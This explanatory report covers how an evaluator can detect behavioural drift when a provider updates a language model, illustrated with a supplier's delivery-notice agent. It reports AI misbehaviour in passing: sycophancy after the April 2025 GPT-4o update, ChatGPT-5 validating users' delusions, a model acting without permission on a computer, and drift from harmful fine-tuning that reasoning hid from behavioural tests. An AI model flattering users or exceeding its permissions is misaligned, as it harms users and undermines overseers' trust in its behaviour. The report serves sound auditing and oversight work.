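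For the null test, each version answers the whole set twice. Kaplan did this for 40 configurations, each a model with particular training and settings. On self-interest (whether a model turns down resources or autonomy beyond what its task needs), two samples from the same configuration typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

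A null test within one session can miss other sources of variation. An unmodified model's results varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so Kaplan recommends running both versions on the same server. A customer who rents a closed model can't control which server it runs on, but can at least alternate between the versions over the same hours.

### How small a change the test can detect

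A test that finds no change may simply have too few cases. Kaplan therefore reports the minimum detectable drift, the smallest true change that a test would detect 80% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It equals 2.8 standard errors. If s is the standard deviation of the differences between the versions across cases, and n is the number of cases, then:

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × s / √n

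The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection.

Suppose the per-case differences for the delivery clause have a standard deviation of 0.35. With 50 cases, the standard error is 0.35/√50, or 0.0495, and the minimum detectable drift is 2.8 times that, or about 14 percentage points. An update that silenced the agent in five of the 50 cases would change the average by 10 points, and the test would miss it about half the time. To detect a drift of 5 points, the evaluator needs (2.8 × 0.35/0.05)², or about 384 cases. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many cases.

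More runs per case also help, up to a point, because they reduce the random part of s but not the part that comes from the update affecting some cases more than others. In the six comparisons Kaplan broke down, the models' randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of the variability in individual replies and the automated scorer for 2% to 16%. Kaplan concludes that more questions improve precision more than a better scorer would.

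Precision also depends on the model's baseline answers. With reasoning on, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B gave the desired answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, and a drift of about 3 points could be detected with 30 questions. Answers varied more with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, and the smallest detectable drift on the same questions rose to about 6.5 to 11 points. For the harmful-request battery, it was 11 to 23 points. Results on borderline deliveries will probably vary as much as those on the noisier sets. Filling the test with easy cases would make the average steadier, but mostly because the update could hardly affect it.

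When a test finds no change, the evaluator should report an equivalence bound, the largest change that could still be present. Kaplan uses whichever end of the 90% confidence interval is further from zero. If the 50-case test gives an average change of −2 points, with an interval from about −10 to +6, the bound is 10 points. With 384 cases and the same average, the interval narrows to about −5 to +1 and the bound is 5 points. The supplier could then tell the factory that the agent's rate of notices has probably changed by no more than 5 points, which is more useful than reporting that the test found no change. Whether 5 points is acceptable depends on the tolerance the firms have agreed.

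### Changes that cancel out

Changes in opposite directions can still cancel out in the average. If the new version drops its notices about five delays and adds notices about five port changes, the 50 verdicts might look like this:

| | New version sends a notice | New version sends none |
|---|---|---|
| Old version sends a notice | 20 | 5 |
| Old version sends none | 5 | 20 |

Both versions send 25 notices across the 50 cases, so the average change is zero, yet they disagree in ten cases, or 20%. Adding more cases of the same kinds wouldn't make the average reveal this disagreement, because it would stay at zero however precisely the evaluator measured it.

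The evaluator has to compare the number of cases where the two versions disagree with a null test, which is the number where two samples from the old version disagree. Ten disagreements between the versions are strong evidence of a change if the old version's samples disagree in two cases, but very weak evidence if they disagree in eight. The evaluator can also pool both versions' runs for each case, split them at random many times, and see how often the random halves disagree at least as much as the versions did.

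Researchers call a correct answer that becomes wrong after an update a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. A clause without an answer key needs a separate count of changes in each direction. Here the agent has dropped 5 of its 25 notices, or 20%, and added 5 others. The dropped notices will cause the factory more trouble than the added ones.

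In Cacioli's study, results changed on 28% of questions between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, with 306 improving and 254 getting worse. For half of these questions, the share of runs answered correctly moved by at least 0.9, so an answer that had been right in nearly every run became wrong in nearly every run, or the reverse. Qwen 3 did worse in law but better in physics, economics and psychology. Similarly, in Kaplan's preliminary run covering seven dispositions, harmful fine-tuning changed the overall score by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for self-interest fell by about 18.

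The delivery test should therefore report delays, port changes and short shipments separately. Smaller groups give less precise results, so with ten port changes and the same standard deviation of 0.35, the minimum detectable drift for that group is 31 points.

### Checking continuously without false alarms

A supplier that rents a model may not know when the provider updates it, so the supplier might test the agent every day. Repeating an ordinary statistical test makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used simulated streams in which nothing changed to evaluate a common monitoring method, which repeats a test on the most recent scores after every new observation. The method raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams.

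*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that an auditor can check after every new result. It needs only black-box access to the two versions. A behaviour score between 0 and 1 measures the property of interest in each version's answer to each prompt. For the delivery agent, the score could be 1 if it sends a notice and 0 if it doesn't. The auditor also sets a tolerance, ε, which is the largest difference between the two versions' score distributions that the test should ignore.

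The test measures evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the versions differ. Before each new prompt, a small neural network, φ, assigns a number between −½ and ½ to every possible score. It learns only from earlier prompts. If the old version then scores b and the new version scores b′, the gambler's wealth, W, changes as follows:

new W = old W × [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε

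The test stops and reports a change once W reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. With α at 5%, the threshold is 20.

Suppose the tolerance is zero and φ assigns 0.2 to a notice and −0.2 to silence, a bet that the new version sends fewer notices. If the old version sends a notice and the new one doesn't, wealth is multiplied by 1.4. The opposite result multiplies it by 0.6, and agreement leaves it unchanged. Nine dropped notices with none added bring wealth to 1.4⁹, or about 20.7, and the test reports a change. A real test usually takes longer because the direction of the bet has to be learned from the data.

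If the update changed nothing, dropped and added notices are equally likely, and the average of 1.4 and 0.6 is 1, so the gambler is playing a fair game. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, implies that a gambler who starts a fair game with one unit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long the game lasts. The auditor can therefore look after every prompt and stop at any time without raising that chance above 1 in 20. The limit holds only if the gambler fixes each bet before seeing the new scores.

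The tolerance, ε, makes the game slightly unfavourable to the gambler. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two versions as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) over all permitted φ. If that distance is at most ε, each case multiplies the gambler's wealth by an average of at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. When ε is 0.05, each case in which the versions agree reduces that wealth by about 5%, so the gambler needs enough disagreements in one direction to outweigh these losses.

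This test can't detect changes that cancel out. Each pair of one dropped and one added notice multiplies wealth by 0.84, so five pairs leave about 0.42 units. A different φ wouldn't help, because φ depends only on the scores and both versions send the same number of notices. The auditor can instead run one test on delays and another on port changes, dividing the accepted risk between them. If each test gets 2.5%, its threshold is 40.

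### What the sequential test detected

Richter and colleagues tried the test on toxic language, using prompts from a public collection and scoring the answers with Perspective API, a service that rates the toxicity of text. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on unsafe answers and saved ten altered copies of each. They compared each copy with its original 48 times, using up to 2,000 prompts and a tolerance of zero. The test detected even the Llama 3 copies closest to the original in almost 80% of trials, and larger changes needed fewer prompts. When both sets of answers came from the same unmodified model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% with up to 4,000 prompts.

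The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of harmless-looking tasks, such as mathematics or converting code to text, and toxicity increased. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the distance they measured when they changed only the original model's sampling settings. In 24 trials for each model, with up to 4,000 prompts, the test always detected the difference. At higher tolerances the detection rate fell, as it should.

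Repeated use of a standard method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, raised false alarms in 8.3% of trials for two of the three models, while the betting test's rate never exceeded 4.2%. With only 24 trials per model, the difference is two false alarms against one or none, so Li's simulations are stronger evidence that repeated testing is a problem.

The supplier has 50 cases, while these tests needed hundreds of prompts. It could rerun cases drawn at random from its set each day, but the result would apply only to those 50. Richter and colleagues also warn that their test isn't designed to detect highly isolated changes. If an update affects only refrigerated goods and the test includes none, repeating the test won't reveal the change.

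### Known doses of harmful training

A null test checks that a measurement stays near zero when nothing has changed, but a measurement that never detects change would pass too. Kaplan therefore also created changes of known size. Kaplan fine-tuned a series of models on 6,000 medical questions, replacing between 0% and 100% of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones, so the models differed only in the share of harmful answers in their training data. Kaplan then compared each model with the one trained only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

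The table below shows how much less drift appeared in Qwen3.5-9B's answers when it reasoned first. Drift is the percentage-point change in the share of self-interest questions that the model answered as desired. The internal reading is how far the model's activations moved along a direction associated with power-seeking, as a share of the movement at a dose of 100%.

| Harmful share of training data | Drift, reasoning on | Drift, reasoning off | Internal reading |
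|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

At a dose of 75%, the drift with reasoning on was 1.2 points, well below the 3.2 points that the test could reliably detect, and the equivalence bound was 2.9 points. With reasoning off, the same weights drifted by 30 points. The internal reading and the behaviour with reasoning off had both already moved 71% of the way. Llama 3.1, which doesn't reason before answering, drifted by 19 points at the same dose. At a dose of 25% with reasoning off, the test also detected no change, but this result was less informative because the bound was 9.2 points.

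A small amount of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points when the model could use 256 tokens. Meaningless filler, such as repeated dots, also seemed to reduce drift, but less than real reasoning did. The model's reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so it wasn't planning harmful answers and then concealing them. Kaplan suggests that training on direct answers may have had less effect on how the model behaves after reasoning, or that reasoning restores some of the effect of its original safety training.

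The internal readings showed that training had changed the model, but a large movement did not mean the change was harmful. Training on correct medical advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content then moved it, yet did not make the model's answers more self-interested. Two training runs on identical data could also differ by up to about 20% of the full movement on some traits.

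### Choosing the test settings

Kaplan's results suggest testing an agent both with the reasoning setting it uses in practice and with reasoning off. Only the first result matters to the factory now, because it reflects how the agent currently handles deliveries. The second can reveal a change that would appear if the supplier later reduced reasoning to save money. If the new version misses three-day delays only with reasoning off, the supplier hasn't broken its promise, but it should repeat the test before changing the reasoning setting.

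The token limit can also affect the comparison. In Kaplan's main experiments, the reasoning model sometimes reached the limit without answering, and Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again. The unmodified model almost never reached the limit, but the model trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the prompts, and the model trained on harmful advice did so on 40%. A later experiment suggested that discarding the longest attempts had hidden some of the drift. If a delivery agent reaches the limit without answering, it sends no notice, so the test should count that attempt as a failure.

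Which model to compare against depends on who is running the test. To isolate the effect of harmful content, Kaplan compared most models with a copy trained on correct advice. But training on correct advice also changed behavior, lowering the Qwen model's refusal rate for harmful requests by 31 percentage points with reasoning off. A supplier trying to find the cause of a change might use a similar control, while the factory should compare the new agent with the baseline version, because the factory is affected by everything the update changes.

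Kaplan studied dispositions in two small models and caused the changes deliberately. No experiment has yet shown that reasoning hides changes in how a model applies a contract clause. The questions also looked like tests, although answers to the most test-like questions drifted no less than answers to the others.

### Errors made by the judge

Software can check whether the agent sent an email and whether the email contains the new date, but a person or a judge model usually has to decide whether a vague message counts as notice. When Kaplan's automated scorer scored 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. It agreed with the reviewers on 96% of the replies that took a clear position. It did worse when a model misunderstood the question, because the scorer still had to put the reply into one of the standard categories.

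Kaplan argues that a judge doesn't need to be more capable than the model it scores, because errors it makes both before and after an update cancel out in the comparison. This works only if both versions' answers trigger the errors equally often. Suppose each version notifies the factory in half of the cases, but the new version puts the revised date at the end of a long email. If the judge overlooks 2% of the old version's notices and 10% of the new version's, the measured rates are 49% and 45%, and the test shows a false drop of 4 percentage points.

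A stronger judge may not remove this problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that stronger judges still had some bias related to answer length and position. The evaluator should therefore ask people to label a sample of messages from each version, without telling them which version wrote each message, and compare the judge's error rates on the two versions. Random errors are less damaging. When Richter and colleagues added random noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually reached the same detection rates.

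### When the judge is updated too

If one judge scores the old agent and an updated judge scores the new one, a change in the judge can look like a change in the agent. Zhang and Yang found an extreme example when they replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as a judge of research proposals. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments on each one, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. The same update didn't cause this failure when the models judged code.

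For a fixed set of cases, the simplest solution is to keep every reply, as Kaplan recommends, and have the same judge score both versions' replies. This makes the comparison fair, but the judge may still be poor. For example, a judge that gives nearly every message the same score would find almost no difference between any two agents.

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples. The evaluator first rejects the judge if it no longer gives different scores to different examples. If the judge ranks the examples differently, by more than noise would explain, the evaluator scores everything again. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, a simple adjustment is enough. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the procedure then gave the matching diagnosis for two later pairs of commercial models. Since a judge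 can fail on one kind of text and not another, the supplier's examples should be real delivery notices.

Continuous monitoring needs a way to tell which model changed. Li uses a fixed set of items, called anchors, that people have already scored, and has the current judge rescore some of them at regular intervals. The anchors never change, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. Li runs one betting test on the anchors and another on the product's new answers, and attributes the change to the judge if the anchor test raises an alarm before the other test does or within a set period after it does.

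With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five new answers, the method detected a judge switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the switch to the product, partly because the new judge was more lenient and the product test detected only falling scores. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test, and in Li's tests on chatbot answers, the method attributed that change correctly in 110 of 120 runs. Using too few anchors could lead to a wrong attribution, which is worse than missing the change. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 answers, the method attributed the effect of an artificially harsher judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

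The supplier could use 200 old messages that both firms have labelled as adequate or inadequate notice. The judge and the agent could easily change at the same time if the supplier rents both models from the same provider. In that case, Li's rule is designed to attribute the change in scores to the judge, because the judge's scores are no longer reliable evidence about the agent. To tell whether the agent had changed, the supplier would have to rescore the stored replies with a judge that still agrees with the human labels.

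## What outside observers have found in deployed models

A regression test helps only if someone knows when to run it and has written a case for the behaviour that changed. Researchers outside the AI companies have therefore compared deployed models before and after suspected updates, monitored them for unannounced changes, and searched pairs of answers for differences that nobody had thought to test for.

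### Before and after an update

The best-known early comparison is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou first released in July 2023. They gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while the share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse.

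Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected that the study had mistaken changed behaviour for lost ability. Every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. The programming answers failed because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test tried to run those marks too. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test and still saw accuracy fall from 84% to 51%, which they attributed partly to the June version being less willing to work step by step when asked.

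The same mistake is possible with the delivery clause. If every test case is a serious delay, a version that calls all delays material gets a perfect score and one that calls none material gets zero, though possibly neither is weighing the facts. Chance was not the problem in the GPT-4 study. Chen and colleagues also repeated the same questions on the same version. Kaplan gives the rates of disagreement as 2.8% and 7.0%, and calls this the closest published counterpart of a null test.

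*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's behaviour reversed while its name stayed the same, unlike the March and June versions of GPT-4, which had different dates in their names. The model was gpt-5-chat-latest, the name under which OpenAI gave developers access to the model behind ChatGPT-5. In the tests, another model, Kimi K2, played a user who was sliding into a delusion or a conspiracy theory over 20 turns of conversation. GPT-5 graded the replies for four helpful behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four harmful ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. The paper compared its results from October 2025 with those that an earlier project, SpiralBench, had obtained in August from the same 14 opening prompts. The model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, and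 roughly the reverse in October.

Fourteen conversations are a small sample, and the two runs came from separate projects. But ChatGPT-4o behaved about the same in both months, so a difference in procedure is unlikely to explain such a large change in ChatGPT-5. The provider can also point a model name ending in "latest" to a new version at any time.

In the same study, Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developers' interface as in the ordinary chat application, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. An evaluator who tests the supplier's model without the supplier's own software around it could therefore be measuring behaviour the factory never encounters.

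Comparing totals can also miss a change in timing. In the chat application, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but ChatGPT-4o did so mostly near the start of a conversation and ChatGPT-5 mostly near the end. Two versions of the delivery agent could likewise send the same number of notices while one sends them a day later, which matters if the agent has promised to notify "promptly".

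### A dated version that still changed

Some providers offer dated versions of a model, which customers expect to stay the same. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested one of them, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, in September 2025 and again a year later. The model read a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. In each round, Facchini sent 5,400 requests with the same pitch, varying only the founder's name, pronouns and university. The prompts had exactly the same text in both rounds.

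In 2025 the model offered founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than other founders, and in 2026 about €13,000 more. A premium for French names over white American ones, worth 0.30 standard deviations in 2025, had vanished by 2026. Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured differed between the two years by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but no single effect did after the analysis allowed for the number of comparisons and the use of only 36 names. Six of the nine effects moved at least twice as far during the year as they did in the five weeks between the second round of measurements and a third.

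An update could affect the delivery clause in the same diffuse way, with slightly fewer notices about delays, slightly more about port changes and a small shift for short shipments. An evaluator who only tests each group separately might find nothing conclusive. A joint test of all the groups could detect the change but wouldn't show which part of the clause to worry about.

Other models in the study varied more over short periods. In five weeks, Claude Fable 5.1's premium for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations. GPT-5.6-sol's premium halved, from 0.34 to 0.17. Facchini attributes this fall to general instability, because the premium had already moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. A supplier that records its baseline in one afternoon may therefore get an unrepresentative result. Spreading the runs over several weeks would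 better show how much a single version varies.

A successor can also keep a tendency but express it differently. DeepSeek's V3.1 model funded elite founders at a rate 7 percentage points higher than other founders and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. When its successor, V4-Pro, was tested a year later, the gaps were 33 points and about €9,000. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have thought the preference had shrunk. For the delivery agent, a test that records only whether a notice went out could miss a new reluctance that shows up as delay or vague wording.

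Several broader surveys cover successive releases of many models. Naser's *Tracing Moral Value Drift across Large Language Model Generations* (2026) tracks moral values across released editions of 14 models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that measured values shift between generations of the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, and that the newer models' values cluster more tightly. *The Moving Target* compares three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five benchmarks of trustworthiness, and finds that the average change between generations was well above the level expected with no drift. A change in values gives some reason to recheck how a model interprets an open-ended term like "reasonable", but none of these surveys tested how the models apply a contract. Kaplan also criticises studies of this kind, including those by Naser, Chen and colleagues, and Kirgis and colleagues,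 for not stating how small a change they could have detected.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting examples of it praising terrible ideas and endorsing their anger or doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is one of the few detailed explanations a developer has given for an unintended change in behaviour.

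OpenAI had combined several changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to release the update.

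OpenAI had both versions, the training records and far more data than any customer, yet it missed the problem because it had no test for it. Its explanation of the cause is also an informed judgement, since it had made several changes at once. A supplier that retrains its agent on customers' ratings could have a similar problem. If customers rate cheerful messages more highly, the agent could learn to play down delays even though nobody had changed the clause.

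### Monitoring for unannounced changes

Running large studies continuously is expensive. The daily-bench project ran standard benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check a model every hour for about 14 cents a year, by sending the single letter "x" and asking for one token in reply.

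The reply itself matters little. Some providers also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, because providers process requests in batches and on different machines. The method therefore collects several responses in each of two periods, averages each token's log probability, and calculates:

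S = (1/k) Σ |a(old, t) − a(new, t)|

Here a(old, t) and a(new, t) are the averages for token t in the two periods, and k is the number of tokens. If two tokens average −0.5 and −2.0 in the first period and −0.7 and −1.6 in the second, S is (0.2 + 0.4)/2, or 0.3. A permutation test shows whether 0.3 is unusually large, using the same random splitting that an evaluator can apply to delivery verdicts. Its p-value is the share of random splits that give an S of at least 0.3.

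Chauvin and colleagues tested this method on 290 altered copies of five open models, some of which differed from the original by a single step of fine-tuning. The statistic was higher for an altered copy than for an unaltered one about 92% of the time. The figure for a test with 100 algebra questions was 88%, and running that test hourly would cost $332 a year.

They then monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three involved models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change.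 When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two companies didn't answer and two declined to give details. One of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

Most providers don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present a method called B3IT that needs only the model's answers. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply.

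A model gives each candidate token a score, z, and the temperature, T, determines how strongly the scores affect the choice. The odds of one token against another are:

p₁/p₂ = e^((z₁ − z₂)/T)

When two tokens have tied scores, the odds between them are even at any temperature. If an update raises the first token's score by 0.01, its odds at a temperature of 1 rise only from 1 to about 1.01. At a temperature of 0.001 they rise to e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, so a prompt that used to produce a mixture of two replies now almost always produces the same one. If the first token had already been ahead by a full point, the model would have given the same reply before and after the update. Low temperature therefore makes tied prompts extremely sensitive to small changes, while other prompts become nearly useless for detecting them.

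Exact ties should almost never happen, but computers round the scores, and small fluctuations in serving can change the outcome of a near-tie. B3IT finds prompts that produce such ties by sending many short inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that get different replies. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one for 78% of 131 endpoints. The method then repeats a few of these prompts at regular intervals and compares the mix of replies with a stored sample. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year, compared with $67 for the best alternative that also needs only the replies, which was slightly less accurate.

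In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, B3IT found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public change log of Together AI, a hosting company, which had begun sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one.

Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, uses ordinary prompts and compares the replies as text. Every few hours it collects 800 short answers to a fixed set of prompts and converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts lie close together. For each prompt it then calculates the energy distance between the old and new answers:

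energy distance = 2 × (average distance between an old and a new answer) − (average distance between two old answers) − (average distance between two new answers)

If nothing has changed, an old answer is about as far from a new one as from another old one, and the result is close to zero. If answers within each period are 0.2 apart on average but old and new answers are 0.5 apart, the result is (2 × 0.5) − 0.2 − 0.2, or 0.6. Stability Monitor adds up the distances for all the prompts and applies a permutation test. It then uses a sequential method that allows for repeated testing to combine the evidence from successive checks.

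Leshin and colleagues validated the monitor by altering a model on their own server without giving the monitor any information about the change. It raised an alarm at the next check when they switched to another family of models, a newer version, different serving software or weights stored at lower precision. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised one alarm for each alteration and none beforehand. On live services, the monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, and the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

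### Why an alarm reveals little about a clause

An alarm may have nothing to do with how an agent interprets its commitments. When Parasail changed its hardware, the model's answers shifted enough for a statistical test to detect, but a delivery agent running on the new machines might still treat a three-day delay the same way. One of the 37 changes that log probability tracking flagged was probably even more superficial. The probabilities stayed the same while the text attached to them changed, as if the provider had only altered how it converted tokens into text.

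The size of the alarm is also weak evidence of whether an agent interprets its commitments differently. S measures how far probabilities moved after the letter "x", and the energy distance measures how different two sets of texts are. A version that writes in a new style could differ greatly from the old one on both measures and still send every notice it should. Another version could raise its threshold for "material" from two days to five while answering general prompts almost as before.

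These monitors would miss some changes in how an agent interprets its commitments. They send their prompts straight to the model, so they can't detect that the supplier has rewritten its own system prompt or that the supplier's software has stopped loading the annex with the definitions. Log probability tracking examines only the first token of a reply. Its developers acknowledge that a provider could shorten answers at busy times without affecting that token. An agent that writes shorter messages might leave out the revised delivery date.

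What a monitor compares new responses with also matters for commitments. In the study of 189 endpoints, log probability tracking compared each day's responses with those of the day before, so a slow drift could pass unnoticed. Stability Monitor compares new answers with a fixed baseline, but after each alarm it replaces that baseline with the latest answers, so it no longer compares the agent with the version the firms had in mind when they signed. The supplier should keep the original sample and compare each new version with it.

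A cheap monitor is most useful for deciding when to run a more expensive test. The supplier could check the model every hour and run its full set of delivery cases after each alarm, and also on a regular schedule in case the monitor misses a change. Borderline delays in that set serve the same purpose as tied prompts in B3IT.

### Looking for differences without a list of questions

Regression tests and monitors start from prompts that someone chose in advance, and neither describes a change that nobody expected. Model diffing tries to describe such changes by comparing two models' behaviour broadly and summarising the differences. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested methods that need only the models' answers.

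The main method collects both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts from WildChat. A language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences, such as "Model A gives more warnings". The method then removes the models' names, groups similar remarks using embeddings, and has a language model summarise each group as one hypothesis. Restoring the names shows which model each group mostly describes, and the method discards any group in which fewer than 65% of the remarks point to the same model.

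The hypotheses then face 500 new prompts. A judge sees one hypothesis and one pair of answers, without knowing which model the hypothesis favours, and decides which answer fits it better or whether it applies to neither. Two numbers summarise the verdicts:

frequency = (pairs where the hypothesis applies) / (all pairs)

accuracy = (pairs where it applies and points to the right model) / (pairs where it applies)

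Kempf and colleagues report both how often a hypothesis applies and how often it is right when it does, because a combined score can mislead. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right gets the same combined score as one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time. For a commitment, the rare but reliable hypothesis may matter more. In one experiment, they compared a Qwen model with a copy trained on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the copy gives harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of 500 pairs (3.4%). A hypothesis about shorter answers applied to 83%.

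They also compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable version and a preview from September 2025, and found differences that Google had not documented. The preview used more headings, tables and mathematical notation, while the stable version wrote in a more conversational, narrative style. A direct count confirmed the difference in tables, which appeared in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's. Even changes of style could affect an agent. If the factory's software looks for the new delivery date in a sentence and the updated agent puts it in a table, the notice might go unread.

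Kempf and colleagues compared a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume the user is a woman with the original model. Neither their main method nor a second one, which compares answers using features inside a separate "reader" model, found the assumption. Both detected shorter answers and occasional garbled text, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues then found that few of the prompts were suited to revealing the assumption, and that the model's answers rarely revealed it even on those.

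An agent's interpretation of a commitment can stay hidden in the same way. Suppose the old version of the supplier's agent took "by the end of the day" to refer to the factory's time zone, and the updated version takes it to refer to the supplier's. As long as both firms are in the same time zone, the two versions will send identical notices. They will differ only once the supplier opens a warehouse in another time zone. Comparing those notices can't reveal the change before then, but comparing the versions' internals, for example with crosscoders, might.

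The supplier can improve its chances by replacing general chat prompts with its own carrier messages. Rare events would still be a problem. If one shipment in 500 changes port, 1,000 messages will contain about two port changes, which is probably too few to form a group of similar remarks. The supplier would have to add more of these cases deliberately, which it can only do for rare events it has thought of. It can turn any hypothesis that emerges, such as "the new version ignores delays at weekends", into new cases for the regression test.

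### Evidence from the agent's own work

The supplier and the factory also have a record of how the agent has handled real shipments, which no outside researcher can see. It covers the whole system, contains awkward situations that nobody would have invented for a test, and shows what the agent does when an order could really be cancelled. A controlled experiment could reproduce some of this but would have to leave out a lot.

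To interpret the record, the factory needs the dates on which goods were due, the dates on which they arrived and the notices sent in between. Counting notices alone would be misleading. Suppose the agent always reports delays of three days or more and never reports shorter ones. If 60 out of 100 delays last at least three days in January, and only 30 out of 100 do in June, the share of delays it reports will halve, although its interpretation of "material" hasn't changed. Comparing delays of the same length before and after the update removes this problem.

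Other explanations for the change remain possible. In the same month, the carrier may have started sending its estimates later, the supplier may have edited the agent's instructions, and the provider may have changed the model or the machines it runs on. Facchini had identical prompts and thousands of answers but still couldn't tell whether the provider had changed how it served GPT-4.1 or had put a different model behind the same name. The 2025 records also lacked the model name that the provider returns with each answer, because the software had not stored it. A supplier should save that name with every notice, along with the system prompt and the settings.

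The best way to find a cause is to change one thing at a time, for instance by running last month's carrier messages through the old model with the new instructions. That requires the old model, which may no longer exist. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. In their documents, the providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes. If the supplier hears about an update in time, it can assign shipments to the two versions at random for a few weeks. Both versions would then handle shipments with the same carriers in the same season, so a lasting difference in notices would come from the update.

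### Developers' comparisons of successive models

Developers have both the old and new versions of a model, and they publish some comparisons in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the same simulated conversations, which test for behaviours such as deception and flattery. Anthropic judged the two to be about equally well aligned overall, but reported that the new model was more likely to act without permission when operating a computer.

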